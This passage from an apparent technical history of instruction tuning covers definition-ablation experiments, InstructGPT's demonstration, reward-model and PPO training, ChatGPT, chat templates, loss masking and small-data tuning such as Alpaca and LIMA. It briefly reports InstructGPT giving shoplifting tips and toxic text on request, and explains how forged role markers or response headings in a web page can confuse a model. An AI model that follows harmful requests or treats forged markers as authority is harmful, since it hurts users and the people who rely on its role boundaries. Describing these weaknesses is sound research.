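Kung and Peng changed the instructions during training instead. They trained the 770-million-parameter T5 on Super-NaturalInstructions and cut each task definition down to its possible answers. A long explanation of how to find the implausible sentence in a story became "Label: 1. Label: 2." For tasks without fixed answers, they deleted the definition entirely. The model trained and tested this way did about as well as the one trained and tested with full definitions. In another experiment, they kept the definitions but replaced the solved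 example with one that had the right format but the wrong answer. This made almost no difference with up to 50 training items per task, and a slight difference with 200.

They then compared the tuned model with random guessing among the permitted labels, which got 42.6% of the classification items right. The untuned model got 12.8%. Training on one item per task raised this to 43%, while the share of outputs that were permitted labels rose from 27% to 97%. Since every correct output is a permitted label, dividing accuracy by this share gives the accuracy among valid answers, which was roughly 47% for the untuned model and 44% for the tuned one. At this stage, training had taught the model to answer in the right form but had not made its valid answers more accurate. With 200 items per task, accuracy reached 52%, about nine points above guessing.

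The comparison of full and reduced definitions is weaker evidence than it seems, because the prompts still included two correctly solved examples. As with GPT-3, the examples show what the task is, so the definition may have been redundant. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model, definitions with two examples scored 54.3 and the examples alone scored 49.3. The model trained on definitions and examples scored 42.1 when tested with only the definition, and 12.4 with only a short task name. It clearly used the definitions, though some of the gain over the task name must come from the answer labels they contain.

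A common reply is that these criticisms apply to models trained on a fixed list of academic tasks, and that later models learned from freer and more varied requests. These later models include InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human demonstrations and preferences, and Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B trained on 52,000 instructions with answers generated by an OpenAI model. Kung and Peng also tested Alpaca, with one solved example in each prompt.

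| Model and how it met the definitions | Measure | Full definitions | Reduced definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, trained and tested with them | Classification, % correct | 59.2 | 56.6 |
| LLaMA-7B, trained and tested with them | Writing tasks, ROUGE-L | 48.8 | 45.8 |
| Alpaca-7B, only tested with them | Classification, % correct | 45.1 | 41.7 |
| Alpaca-7B, only tested with them | Writing tasks, ROUGE-L | 44.4 | 34.8 |

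Alpaca lost almost ten points on writing tasks when the definition was removed, so it was using the definition's content. This only partly supports the reply, because LLaMA-7B was trained on reduced definitions before its test and could learn to rely on the example, while Alpaca was not. A fair comparison would require training LLaMA-7B on full definitions and removing them only in the test. On classification tasks, where the reduced definitions still list the labels, Alpaca lost little more than LLaMA-7B did.

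### Short answers and fixed conditions

All these collections drew heavily on datasets that researchers could grade automatically, so the answers were mostly labels, phrases copied from a passage or single sentences. A model could do well on such tests without writing anything longer, such as a letter or a recipe. Wang and colleagues list the skew toward short responses as a limitation of their collection, despite its 1,616 tasks. Wei and colleagues say their instructions were typically one sentence long.

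Some instructions did contain constraints. The "things to avoid" field in Natural Instructions lists conditions that an answer must not break. For tasks that require a small change to a text, adding this field to a one-line prompt raised BART's score from 34 to 58. However, the researchers who designed each task set these conditions in advance and used the same ones for every item. The tests hardly covered limits that users add to their own requests. T0's developers removed prompts that required explicit counting, which would have excluded a request for tiramisu "in exactly three steps".

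The scores could not have measured how well models followed such limits either. Suppose the reference answer is a 60-word recipe in three steps, and a model reproduces it and adds a fourth step of ten words. The shared sequence is 60 words, which is the whole reference and 86% of the output. ROUGE-L usually combines these two shares into a score of about 92 out of 100, even though the extra step breaks the only constraint in the request.

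## 2022: training on human demonstrations and preferences

People can easily tell when an answer breaks an instruction, for example when a recipe requested in three steps has four. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used these judgments to train models. They hired about 40 contractors, called labelers, to write good answers to prompts and to rank models' answers. They used this data to train GPT-3 in three sizes, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, and called the resulting models InstructGPT.

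### Demonstrations

OpenAI first needed prompts written as instructions. Customers seldom sent such prompts to GPT-3, presumably because it handled them badly, so the labelers wrote the first ones. They made up some tasks freely, wrote others as an instruction with several solved examples, and based the rest on uses that people had described when applying for access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI trained an early model on this material and offered it to customers in January 2021. Most of the data for the later steps came from prompts that customers typed into that model's test page.

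| Step | Training prompts | Written by labelers | Sent by customers | What the labelers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Ranked answers | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 model answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The count of demonstrations slightly overstates how much the labelers wrote. When a labeler wrote an instruction with several solved examples, the researchers made several training items from it by showing different examples each time. The answers were also short. Half of those written for the labelers' own prompts had 18 tokens or fewer.

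The requests differed a lot from the academic tasks of FLAN and T0. In the prompts used for ranking, 46% of customers' requests were for new text such as a story or an advertisement, 11% were for ideas, and only 3.5% were for classification. About a quarter of the prompts in both labeled sets contained an explicit constraint that somebody had attached to that particular request, unlike the fixed conditions in Natural Instructions.

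Supervised fine-tuning then raised the probability of each labeler's answer, token by token, in 16 passes over the data. After the first pass, the model got worse at predicting demonstrations it had not seen, but people's ratings of its answers kept improving. The next-token loss was therefore a poor guide to which answers people preferred.

### Ranked answers and the reward model

For the ranking step, a labeler saw one prompt with four to nine answers, mostly from models trained on demonstrations, and put them in order. Four answers give six pairs to compare, and nine give 36. The researchers used these pairs to train a reward model, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters whose last layer outputs a single number instead of probabilities for the next token. If r(x, y) is the number for prompt x and answer y, the loss for one pair is

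loss = −log σ( r(x, y_better) − r(x, y_worse) )

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between two answers' scores into the predicted probability that a labeler prefers the first answer. Suppose a tiramisu recipe in three steps scores 1.2 and one in four steps scores 0.2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73. If the labeler preferred the three-step recipe, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the labeler preferred the four-step recipe, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31, and training pushes the two scores in the opposite direction, almost three times as hard.

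The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same loss as scores of 1.2 and 0.2. Because of this, the researchers shifted all scores before the next training stage so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero. The loss also contains no rule about steps, length or truth. The reward model can learn from the rankings that a fourth step is a fault only if labelers noticed such faults and ranked the answers accordingly.

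The researchers had to process all pairs from one prompt together. When they shuffled the pairs into one dataset, where the same answer could appear in up to eight pairs, the reward model overfitted in a single pass.

To test whether the scores reflected more than the habits of particular labelers, the researchers divided the labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by labelers in the held-out group. Two labelers agreed only 72.6% of the time, so the models could hardly have scored much higher. Most comparisons in the data were ranked by only one labeler each.

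### Reinforcement learning against the reward model

In the last step, the model writes its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In each round of the algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the model answers 512 prompts, the reward model scores each finished answer, and another network estimates what score to expect. Training then makes tokens more likely if they led to a better result than expected and less likely if they led to a worse one. To keep each round's changes small, PPO stops rewarding a change in a token's probability once it is more than about 20% from its value at the start of the round. Over the whole run, the model wrote about 256,000 answers, roughly eight per prompt.

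Training maximises

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(z) ]

Here π is the model in training, y is an answer it writes to prompt x, π_SFT is the model fine-tuned on demonstrations, and z is a passage from GPT-3's pretraining data. E stands for an average. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8.

Training on the reward r(x, y) alone would favour any text that scores well, including odd text unlike anything labelers ranked, for which the score may mean little. The β term limits this by penalizing the model for moving away from the fine-tuned one. If every token of a 100-token answer became 1.5 times as likely as it was after fine-tuning, the logarithm of the ratio would be 100 × log 1.5, or about 40.5. With β at 0.02, the penalty would be 0.02 × 40.5 = 0.81, which would cancel most of the one-point advantage of the three-step recipe. The average of this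 log ratio over the model's answers is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure used in context distillation. People gave low ratings to models trained with β at 0 or at 2, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

The γ term continues ordinary pretraining alongside the reinforcement learning. This reduces the loss of skill on tasks the reward does not cover, but does not always eliminate it. The table shows results for the largest models with few-shot prompts. SQuAD v2 and DROP test reading comprehension and are scored by F1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer.

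| Test | GPT-3 | PPO without the γ term | PPO with the γ term |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (F1) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Some of the drop on reading comprehension may come from wordier answers, since each extra word lowers F1. A stronger penalty could not replace the pretraining data. When the researchers raised β to a hundred times its usual value in the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the declines on SQuAD and DROP remained. They normally use "InstructGPT" to mean the version with both the penalty and the pretraining data, which labelers liked about as much as the version without pretraining data.

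### How people rated the answers

Labelers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The smaller model still had not overtaken the larger one in general ability. On HellaSwag, which tests choosing the right ending for a passage, it scored 55% without examples, while GPT-3 scored 78%. The labelers' preference shows how much of an untuned model's ability can go unused when it continues a request instead of answering it.

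Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons. Two researchers each spent an hour looking for a few-shot prompt that would make GPT-3 follow instructions, and labelers still preferred InstructGPT in 71% of comparisons when GPT-3 used the better prompt. The test prompts came from customers whose data had not been used in training. Many of these customers had written their prompts for an earlier InstructGPT, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the result hardly changed on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. A new group of labelers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as the original labelers did.

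An overall preference could reflect tone or accuracy as much as obedience, so the separate ratings of instruction following matter. InstructGPT attempted the correct instruction and kept to explicit constraints more often than GPT-3 did. Ouyang and colleagues present both ratings as bar charts averaged over the three model sizes, so the charts show the direction of the difference more clearly than its size. For tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the supplied text, they report that InstructGPT added made-up information in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%.

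In one example that OpenAI published, the prompt contains a recipe for stuffed zucchini that stops just before the dish goes into the oven, and asks for a shopping list based on it. GPT-3 continued the recipe with "Bake, uncovered, at 350° for 20-25 minutes" and a note on when the cheese is done, but wrote no list. InstructGPT also continued the recipe with the same baking instruction, but then wrote a list, with quantities that were mostly not in the recipe, such as eight zucchini. The labeler's demonstration contained only a list of nine ingredients.

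In another pair, the prompt asked for one positive and one negative trend from a news story about jobs, as two bullet points, each with a hyphen, a capital letter and a full stop. GPT-3 wrote three more paragraphs of news. InstructGPT followed the layout exactly, but its positive trend was that recent job gains had been greater than in earlier months, when according to the story they had slowed. A program that checked only the layout would have passed this answer. The researchers chose these two prompts and three others from a set of 15 to show a range of tasks, but did not select among the outputs.

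OpenAI also trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 data, with about a million examples from each. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79%. Both versions did about as well as GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt, and worse than the model trained on fewer than 13,000 demonstrations. OpenAI's explanation was that classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what customers wanted, and that academic datasets contain less varied inputs. The comparison favours InstructGPT, since its training prompts came from the same source as the test. It shows that FLAN and T0 were a poor match for OpenAI's customers, but provides little evidence about which data would work better for academic tasks.

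### What the rankings added to the demonstrations

Ouyang and colleagues rated the models from each stage of training. From worst to best, the ranking was GPT-3, GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt, the model trained only on demonstrations, and the models trained with PPO. Training on demonstrations alone therefore beat the best prompt the researchers had found. Preference training clearly improved the results further, and labelers chose InstructGPT over the demonstration model in 73% of comparisons.

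The difference between the two stages is clearest on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite answers based on popular misconceptions. These are automatic scores for the largest models, whose prompts began with six example questions and answers.

| Model | True answers | True and informative answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28% | 25% |
| Trained on demonstrations | 52% | 27% |
| InstructGPT | 71% | 69% |

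Training on demonstrations almost doubled the share of true answers, but nearly all of the gain came from uninformative answers, such as refusals to comment. After preference training, most true answers were also informative. The size of this second gain is doubtful. In their acknowledgements, Ouyang and colleagues thank two of TruthfulQA's creators for pointing out that the automatic scoring exaggerated the PPO models' improvement. When people graded the answers, the improvement over GPT-3 was small but statistically significant.

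Such a pattern is plausible because the two kinds of data contain different information. A demonstration of a three-step recipe shows the model one good answer, but it doesn't show that a four-step recipe would be a mistake. The next-token loss also gives the number of steps no more weight than the choice between "whisk" and "beat". In the ranking step, labelers judge whole answers produced by models, so a single extra step can lower a recipe's rank. The rankings can also reward things that the demonstrations lack. In four of the five published samples that include a demonstration, InstructGPT's answer is longer than the labeler's, which suggests that labelers liked more detail than they had supplied.

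The comparison of stages is imperfect because PPO started from a different version of the demonstration model than the one rated, trained with two passes over the demonstrations and some pretraining text mixed in. There was also no test of whether the labelers could have achieved the same gain by spending their ranking time writing more demonstrations.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the post that announced InstructGPT as the default in its API, describes the procedure as "unlocking" abilities that GPT-3 already had, because the training used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining. According to the InstructGPT paper, fine-tuning the largest model on demonstrations took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (one is a day's work at a thousand trillion operations per second) and the PPO training took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. So little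 training limits how much the model could have learned, but it doesn't prove that the model learned nothing new.

### French, Swedish and code

Stronger support comes from requests in French and Swedish, which the training data hardly covered because at least 96% of it was in English. When the researchers asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments in French. InstructGPT wrote the story in French, though part of it was set in the Roman forum. When asked in Swedish for a similar story, GPT-3 again produced writing tasks, while InstructGPT told the story mostly in English and kept the Swedish word for frog.

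GPT-3 must have learned its French in pretraining, and training on tens of thousands of prompts, nearly all of them in English, was apparently enough to change how it responded to a French request. The Swedish story shows that the model had learned to answer requests in other languages, as its trainers wanted, but also to answer them in English, as nearly all its examples did.

Something similar happened when the researchers showed both models a short program and asked what a list in it was for. GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options, while InstructGPT explained what the list stored, though not quite correctly. But GPT-3 answered the question in about half of its attempts, so in this case training on demonstrations and preferences mostly made an existing behaviour more reliable. These examples are anecdotal, because Ouyang and colleagues picked the prompts to illustrate the point and did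 not measure how often InstructGPT followed instructions in other languages or about code.

### Where InstructGPT failed

InstructGPT often accepted false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, among them that a sock helps the brain out of its altered state, before adding that no hard evidence supported them. The researchers suspect that too few of the training prompts contained a false assumption. The model also hedged when the answer was plain. When asked what happens to a pumpkin hit by a fast cannonball, it began by saying that nobody could predict this accurately. This hedging probably came from the rankings, because the instructions told labelers to reward humility about what one knows, and the reward model learned to reward it too.

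Constraints remained difficult for the models, particularly when a request contained several. The paper's example is a list of ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. Some single constraints were difficult too, such as writing a summary in a fixed number of sentences. The reward model may be part of the problem because it gives one score for the whole answer. A well-written list with two films from the wrong decade can therefore score higher than a clumsy list that meets every condition.

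InstructGPT was better than GPT-3 at following instructions, including harmful ones. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 wrote a list of other dubious questions, while InstructGPT gave tips. InstructGPT also produced more toxic text than GPT-3 when a prompt demanded maximally biased and offensive language. The researchers considered this compliance perhaps the greatest limitation of their models. They had told labelers to prioritize helpfulness to the user when producing the training data, and to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation.

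### ChatGPT

Not all the models that customers used in 2022 went through the three steps. According to the data company Scale AI, quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*, OpenAI trained davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations and highly scored model answers. Only its successor davinci-003, released in late November, used reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human judgments can therefore shape a model without PPO when they are used to select the answers it imitates.

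OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 (HISTORY.com, *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*, 2025). *Introducing ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2022) described it as a sibling of InstructGPT that could also answer follow-up questions, admit mistakes and challenge incorrect premises. OpenAI used the same training method as for InstructGPT, but human trainers now wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant with suggestions from a model (OpenAI, 2022). OpenAI combined these conversations with the InstructGPT data, converted into dialogue.

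With ChatGPT, conversation became the usual way to make requests of a model. A user who receives a tiramisu recipe in four steps can reply "make it three", which makes sense only alongside the earlier messages. Since then, many developers have adopted direct preference optimisation, a 2023 method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Many have also added rewards computed by programs.

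## How training data mark where the instruction ends and the answer begins

A language model receives a whole conversation as a single sequence of tokens, even though a chat window shows the user's messages and the model's replies in separate boxes. Developers teach the model which tokens are its own to write by putting markers between the messages and by using a loss mask, which leaves everything except the model's answers out of the training loss. The mask is used only during training, but the markers are part of the text, so the model also receives them when someone uses it.

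### The masked loss

Supervised fine-tuning joins a request and its answer into one text of tokens x₁ to x_T. Let mₜ be 0 if token t belongs to the instruction and 1 if it belongs to the answer. The masked loss is

L = Σₜ mₜ × (−log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)) / Σₜ mₜ

If every mₜ were 1, this would be the pretraining loss averaged over the text. The table shows the calculation for a very short version of the tiramisu request, using invented probabilities and counting each word as one token.

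| Token | Mask m | Probability | −log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| (marker: user's turn opens) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tiramisu | 0 | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| in | 0 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| three | 0 | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| steps | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| (marker: turn ends) | 0 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| (marker: assistant's turn opens) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Whisk. | 1 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| Layer. | 1 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Chill. | 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
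| (marker: turn ends) | 1 | 0.10 | 2.30 |

The losses on the four answer tokens add up to 5.52, so the masked loss is 5.52 / 4 = 1.38. Without the mask, all eleven rows would count and the loss would be 21.64 / 11 = 1.97. The word "Tiramisu" alone would contribute more than the whole answer, because nothing before it indicates which dessert this user wants.

The masked request remains part of the model's input, and the probability of "Whisk." depends on every earlier token. Training therefore changes how the network processes the instruction, but only as far as this helps to predict the answer.

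*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reasons for masking the prompt. A model needs to write responses, not users' questions, and training on the prompts wastes effort and may lead the model to memorise them. *Jais and Jais-chat* (2023), which describes two Arabic-centred models, adds that masking keeps short responses from being penalised. Without masking, the answer in the example would make up only a quarter of the loss.

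The division by Σ mₜ can be done over a whole batch or within each answer. If a batch holds this recipe and a 400-token essay, and the developer pools all answer tokens before dividing, the essay counts a hundred times as much as the recipe. Averaging within each answer first gives them equal weight. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes adjusting the learning rate instead when training a Polish model, multiplying it by the square root of the ratio of the batch's token count to a baseline count. A batch with four times the baseline count therefore used twice the learning rate.

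### From headings to role tokens

Early markers were ordinary text. Askell and colleagues labelled the person's turns "Human:" in their sample conversations, and Alpaca's developers used the headings "Instruction:" and "Response:", each after three hash signs. A base model can use such headings as cues, just as it uses "Answer:". But if a user asks for a summary of a web page that contains Alpaca's response heading, the model receives the same tokens in the middle of the page as it does where its answer should begin.

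OpenAI's Chat Markup Language (ChatML) was an early attempt at a standard layout with special tokens. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, templates derived from it begin each message with an opening token and the name of a role, and end it with a closing token. The usual roles are system, user and assistant, and the system message holds the developer's standing instructions.

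A special token differs from ordinary text because the tokenizer, which turns text into numbers for the network, reserves a number for it. Suppose the marker that opens the assistant's turn has the number 100,001. The chat program inserts this number itself. If a user types the characters that developers use to write the marker, the tokenizer can split them into brackets, letters and word pieces, which have other numbers. *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024) describes this rule for a Korean model, whose developers wanted to keep each role distinct from anything in the user's instruction.

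The protection depends on the program around the model. If the program pastes the whole conversation into one string and then converts it to tokens with special tokens switched on, a user who types the right characters inserts the real marker. Even a marker that nobody can forge shows only where a text came from, not whose instructions should take priority.

When the model is about to reply, the template's code also opens an assistant turn at the end of the prompt and leaves it empty. Like adding "Answer:" to the tiramisu prompt, this indicates that an answer comes next, but it is much stronger evidence. "Answer:" occurs in all sorts of web pages, whereas in the fine-tuning data an answer follows the assistant marker every time, so a trained model gives very little probability to another request at that point.

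The spelling of the markers is a convention, so developers can choose the layout, but they have to use the same one in training and afterwards. Zephyr and Tülu, two openly released families of tuned models, use a separate label for each role. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) prints the templates of two models that write by filling in blanks instead of going from left to right. LLaDA's template has a token on each side of the role's name, while Dream's uses a ChatML layout and inserts "You are a helpful assistant." as a default system message.

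### Learning to stop

A base model learns to predict the end of a document, but not the end of a turn. Fine-tuning adds a token for the end of a turn and includes it in the loss on the answer. Generation stops at this token, as it does at the end-of-document token.

In the table, the end-of-turn marker has a probability of only 0.1 after "Chill.", so nine times out of ten the model would write something else, quite possibly a fourth step. Training that raises this probability therefore helps the model meet the recipe's constraint as well as stop rambling. Masking every marker would remove this part of the training. The Bielik report, for instance, lists control tokens among the masked tokens. If a model's end-of-turn token is masked under such a rule, the model is not directly trained to stop.

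In an exercise suggested by the RLHF textbook, the reader fine-tunes OLMo 2 1B, a small open base model, on human-written answers and prints its responses every 50 steps. At the start, the model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed role markers. After a few hundred steps, it answers the same prompts concisely and stops. The exercise combines the template, the mask and good example answers, so it can't show how much each contributes.

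In conversations with several turns, developers can train on every assistant turn or only on the last one. HyperCLOVA X's developers masked everything except the assistant's turns. In the example of the user who got a tiramisu recipe in four steps and replied "make it three", training on every assistant turn teaches the model to write both the faulty recipe and the corrected one. Training only on the last turn leaves out the faulty recipe, but it also discards earlier answers that were good.

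### Training on the instruction as well

Researchers began testing instruction masking closely only after it had become standard. In *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on the same datasets twice, once with the usual mask and once with the instruction tokens included in the loss. They excluded the template's tokens from the loss both times. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to one from davinci-003.

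| Training data | Examples | Loss on answers only | Loss on instructions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less MMLU Chat | 13,533 | 4.42 | 9.78 |
| Less BBH ICL | 13,533 | 36.20 | 44.15 |
| Alpagasus Dolly 9k | 9,229 | 21.54 | 30.77 |
| LIMA | 1,030 | 33.06 | 32.94 |

Including the instructions helped most when they were long and the answers short, as in Less MMLU Chat. It also helped more when there were fewer examples, in a comparison that kept the ratio of instruction length to answer length at about ten. LIMA, a set of carefully chosen examples, gained nothing on this measure even though it is small.

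Shi and colleagues think the extra loss works by reducing overfitting. A model with only a few answer tokens to learn from can memorise them, while long instructions give it more text to fit. Their measurements on LIMA are consistent with this: including the instructions raised the loss on LIMA's own answers from 1.37 to 1.45, but lowered it on unseen answers from another dataset from 1.32 to 1.17. This also weakens the usual argument that training on prompts encourages memorisation, at least for small datasets. The choice of data mattered far more than the mask. Even after its score doubled, the model trained on Less MMLU Chat won less than a third as often as the one trained on LIMA. Shi and colleagues do not propose replacing the standard method.

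Developers can also give the instruction a weight between 0 and 1 in the training loss. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) varied the weights of prompt and answer tokens separately in steps of 0.2. They trained 525 models, using five base models and three datasets. The usual setting, 0 for the prompt and 1 for the answer, never gave the best average score over five benchmarks. Full weight on both was best in one of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. On IFEval, a test of verifiable constraints, the best prompt weight averaged 0.48.

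Choosing the best weights for each combination improved the average score by 6.55% over the usual loss, but this figure is probably too high. Chatterjee and colleagues picked the best of 35 settings on the same benchmarks they used to report the gain, and the highest of 35 noisy scores will usually beat a fixed one even if the weights make no difference. Six of the 15 gains were above 10%, and the other nine were below 5%. Some differences between settings can't come from the balance of prompt and answer, because when the prompt has weight 0, lowering the answer's weight only scales the whole loss.

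*Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025) reports a single comparison on 30,000 synthetic examples, with an average of 39.4 when the loss covered the full text and 38.7 when the prompt was masked. Masking the instruction is therefore mostly a convention. It is a reasonable default when answers are long and plentiful, but the experiments don't show that a model needs it to learn to answer.

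### Masking what tools return

The evidence is stronger for masking the output of tools. An agent is a model that works on a task by calling software tools, such as a program that runs tests, and reading their output. A record of its work alternates between the model's actions and the tools' output, which may be long error logs or entire files.

In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) tested this mask in the open midtraining recipe that NVIDIA published in October 2026. They midtrained two copies of a Nemotron base model on 100 billion tokens each, one with tool responses included in the loss and one with them masked, then gave both the same supervised fine-tuning. On SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to fix real software bugs, the masked version solved 37.8% of tasks on the first attempt and the unmasked version solved 27.5%. With three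 attempts per task, the scores were 53.0% and 41.6%.

These are single runs, but Singhal and colleagues attribute differences of only one or two points to chance. The size of the effect is surprising because agent records made up only 10 to 15% of the training data. They suggest that predicting long, noisy outputs takes capacity away from learning the agent's own actions. Other groups deliberately train on tool responses to teach a model how its environment reacts. Singhal and colleagues say only that this "did not work out of the box" in their experiments, so a different training recipe might benefit from it.

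The same recipe applies the chat template only to agent records, while code repositories, bug reports and the other data keep their natural form. The researchers also mask repeated delimiters, hashes and timestamps, which a model does not need to imitate.

### Missing and mismatched templates

If a tuned model has learned to answer after particular markers, removing them should bring back some of the base model's behaviour. Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, tested this on one habit of tuned models, the disclaimer that they are just an AI without feelings. He asked eight models of up to 9 billion parameters questions such as what it feels like to be them. Disclaimers appeared in 53% of responses with the template, 36% without it, and 12% from the corresponding base models. The habit therefore depends partly on the template and partly on parameters that fine-tuning changed. Removing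 the template also moved the tuned models' internal activations closer to the base models'. They were then on average 38% of the way from the base model's activations to those of the tuned model with its template.

Leaving out the chat template isn't always harmful. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) compared fourteen models asked for a metaphor about time. Most answers with templates described time as a river or a weaver, while answers without them also described it as a mirror, an architect, a currency or a shadow. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), adding the template lowered accuracy on maths questions for all six models tested. Each prompt contained one solved example, so it already resembled a document with an obvious continuation.

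A missing template can do more damage during further training. *The Future of Facts* (2026) first tried to teach instruction-tuned models new facts by training them on plain sentences, which strongly degraded their ability to follow instructions. To keep the models to their chat format, the paper then wrapped every sentence as a user message and never used the assistant's turn. The models therefore trained on the user's words, which the usual mask excludes.

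A template can help or hurt a base model, depending on what the model was trained on. For *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 maths questions and had another model judge whether each response answered the question or merely continued the text. Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with a template from DeepSeek's R1 project that describes a conversation between a user and an assistant. Qwen2.5 models answered every time without any template. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5's pretraining text included questions followed directly by answers.

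For the Qwen2.5-Math models, templates also lowered accuracy. The scores are averages over five maths benchmarks.

| Form of the prompt | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 33.1 | 38.2 |
| Qwen's chat template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Four solved examples | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| R1 template | 7.9 | 0.0 |

The larger model scored zero because of the template, not because it lacked mathematical ability. Even solved examples, which had helped GPT-3 a lot, made the results worse.

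Liu and colleagues trained the smaller model by reinforcement learning with each template. Given suitable questions, it reached about 40% accuracy with the R1 template, Qwen's template or no template. Training added about seven points to the model's original accuracy on the bare question. The gain seems to be 32 points when measured from its original accuracy with the R1 template, but 25 of those points only restore accuracy lost by using that template.

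## 2023 to 2026: how little training makes a model follow instructions

InstructGPT's first training step used fewer than 13,000 demonstrations. Other researchers then tried to make models follow instructions with less. They had models write the examples, cut the number of examples to about a thousand, replaced training with three examples in the prompt, and deleted the instructions from the training data. In each case, the model still mostly answered requests instead of continuing them. Few of these experiments measured whether the model also obeyed stated constraints.

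### Examples written by a model

Writing instruction data by hand is slow because someone has to think of new tasks and know how to solve them. *Self-Instruct* (2022) used a base model for both. The model generated tasks with answers, and the researchers filtered them and trained the same model on what remained. The knowledge in those answers came almost entirely from the base model, so this training mainly changes how the model responds.

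*Self-Instruct* allowed tasks with or without supplied text and noted that there is often no strict boundary between the two. For example, "Write an essay about school safety" can be a complete instruction, or the instruction can be to write about the following topic, with "school safety" as the supplied text.

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, used a stronger model, davinci-003, to write the training data. They showed it examples from *Self-Instruct*'s 175 human-written pairs, and it produced 52,000 new instructions with answers for less than $500. Training LLaMA-7B on them took three hours on eight processors and cost less than $100. Five of the researchers then compared answers from Alpaca and davinci-003 without knowing which model wrote which, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons to 89. With so few comparisons, chance alone could shift Alpaca's share of wins by about seven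 percentage points either way.

Alpaca learned to give short answers like davinci-003's, but it made up facts more often. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, though the city lost that status in 1974. This fits the idea that such training passes on a way of answering more easily than knowledge.

### A thousand chosen examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into what they call the superficial alignment hypothesis. They propose that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, roughly their word for post-training, teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If so, they argue, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a model.

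To test it, they trained the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on exactly 1,000 examples.

| Source | Examples | Average answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites | 400 | 527 |
| wikiHow, a site of how-to articles | 200 | 1,811 |
| Reddit stories written to a given premise | 150 | 274 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 50 | 92 |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 334 |

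LIMA took only highly rated answers from Stack Exchange and dropped any that were short, very long or in the first person. The answers its researchers wrote themselves kept to one tone and often acknowledged the question before answering it. The requests varied a lot, but the answers all resembled those of a helpful assistant. The thousand examples also contain more text than their number suggests, about 750,000 tokens, roughly half of it from wikiHow articles.

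People then compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with davinci-003. They preferred GPT-4's answer in the remaining 57% of its comparisons. LIMA also did better than the same base model trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. When the researchers checked 50 of LIMA's answers themselves, 44 met the prompt's requirements.

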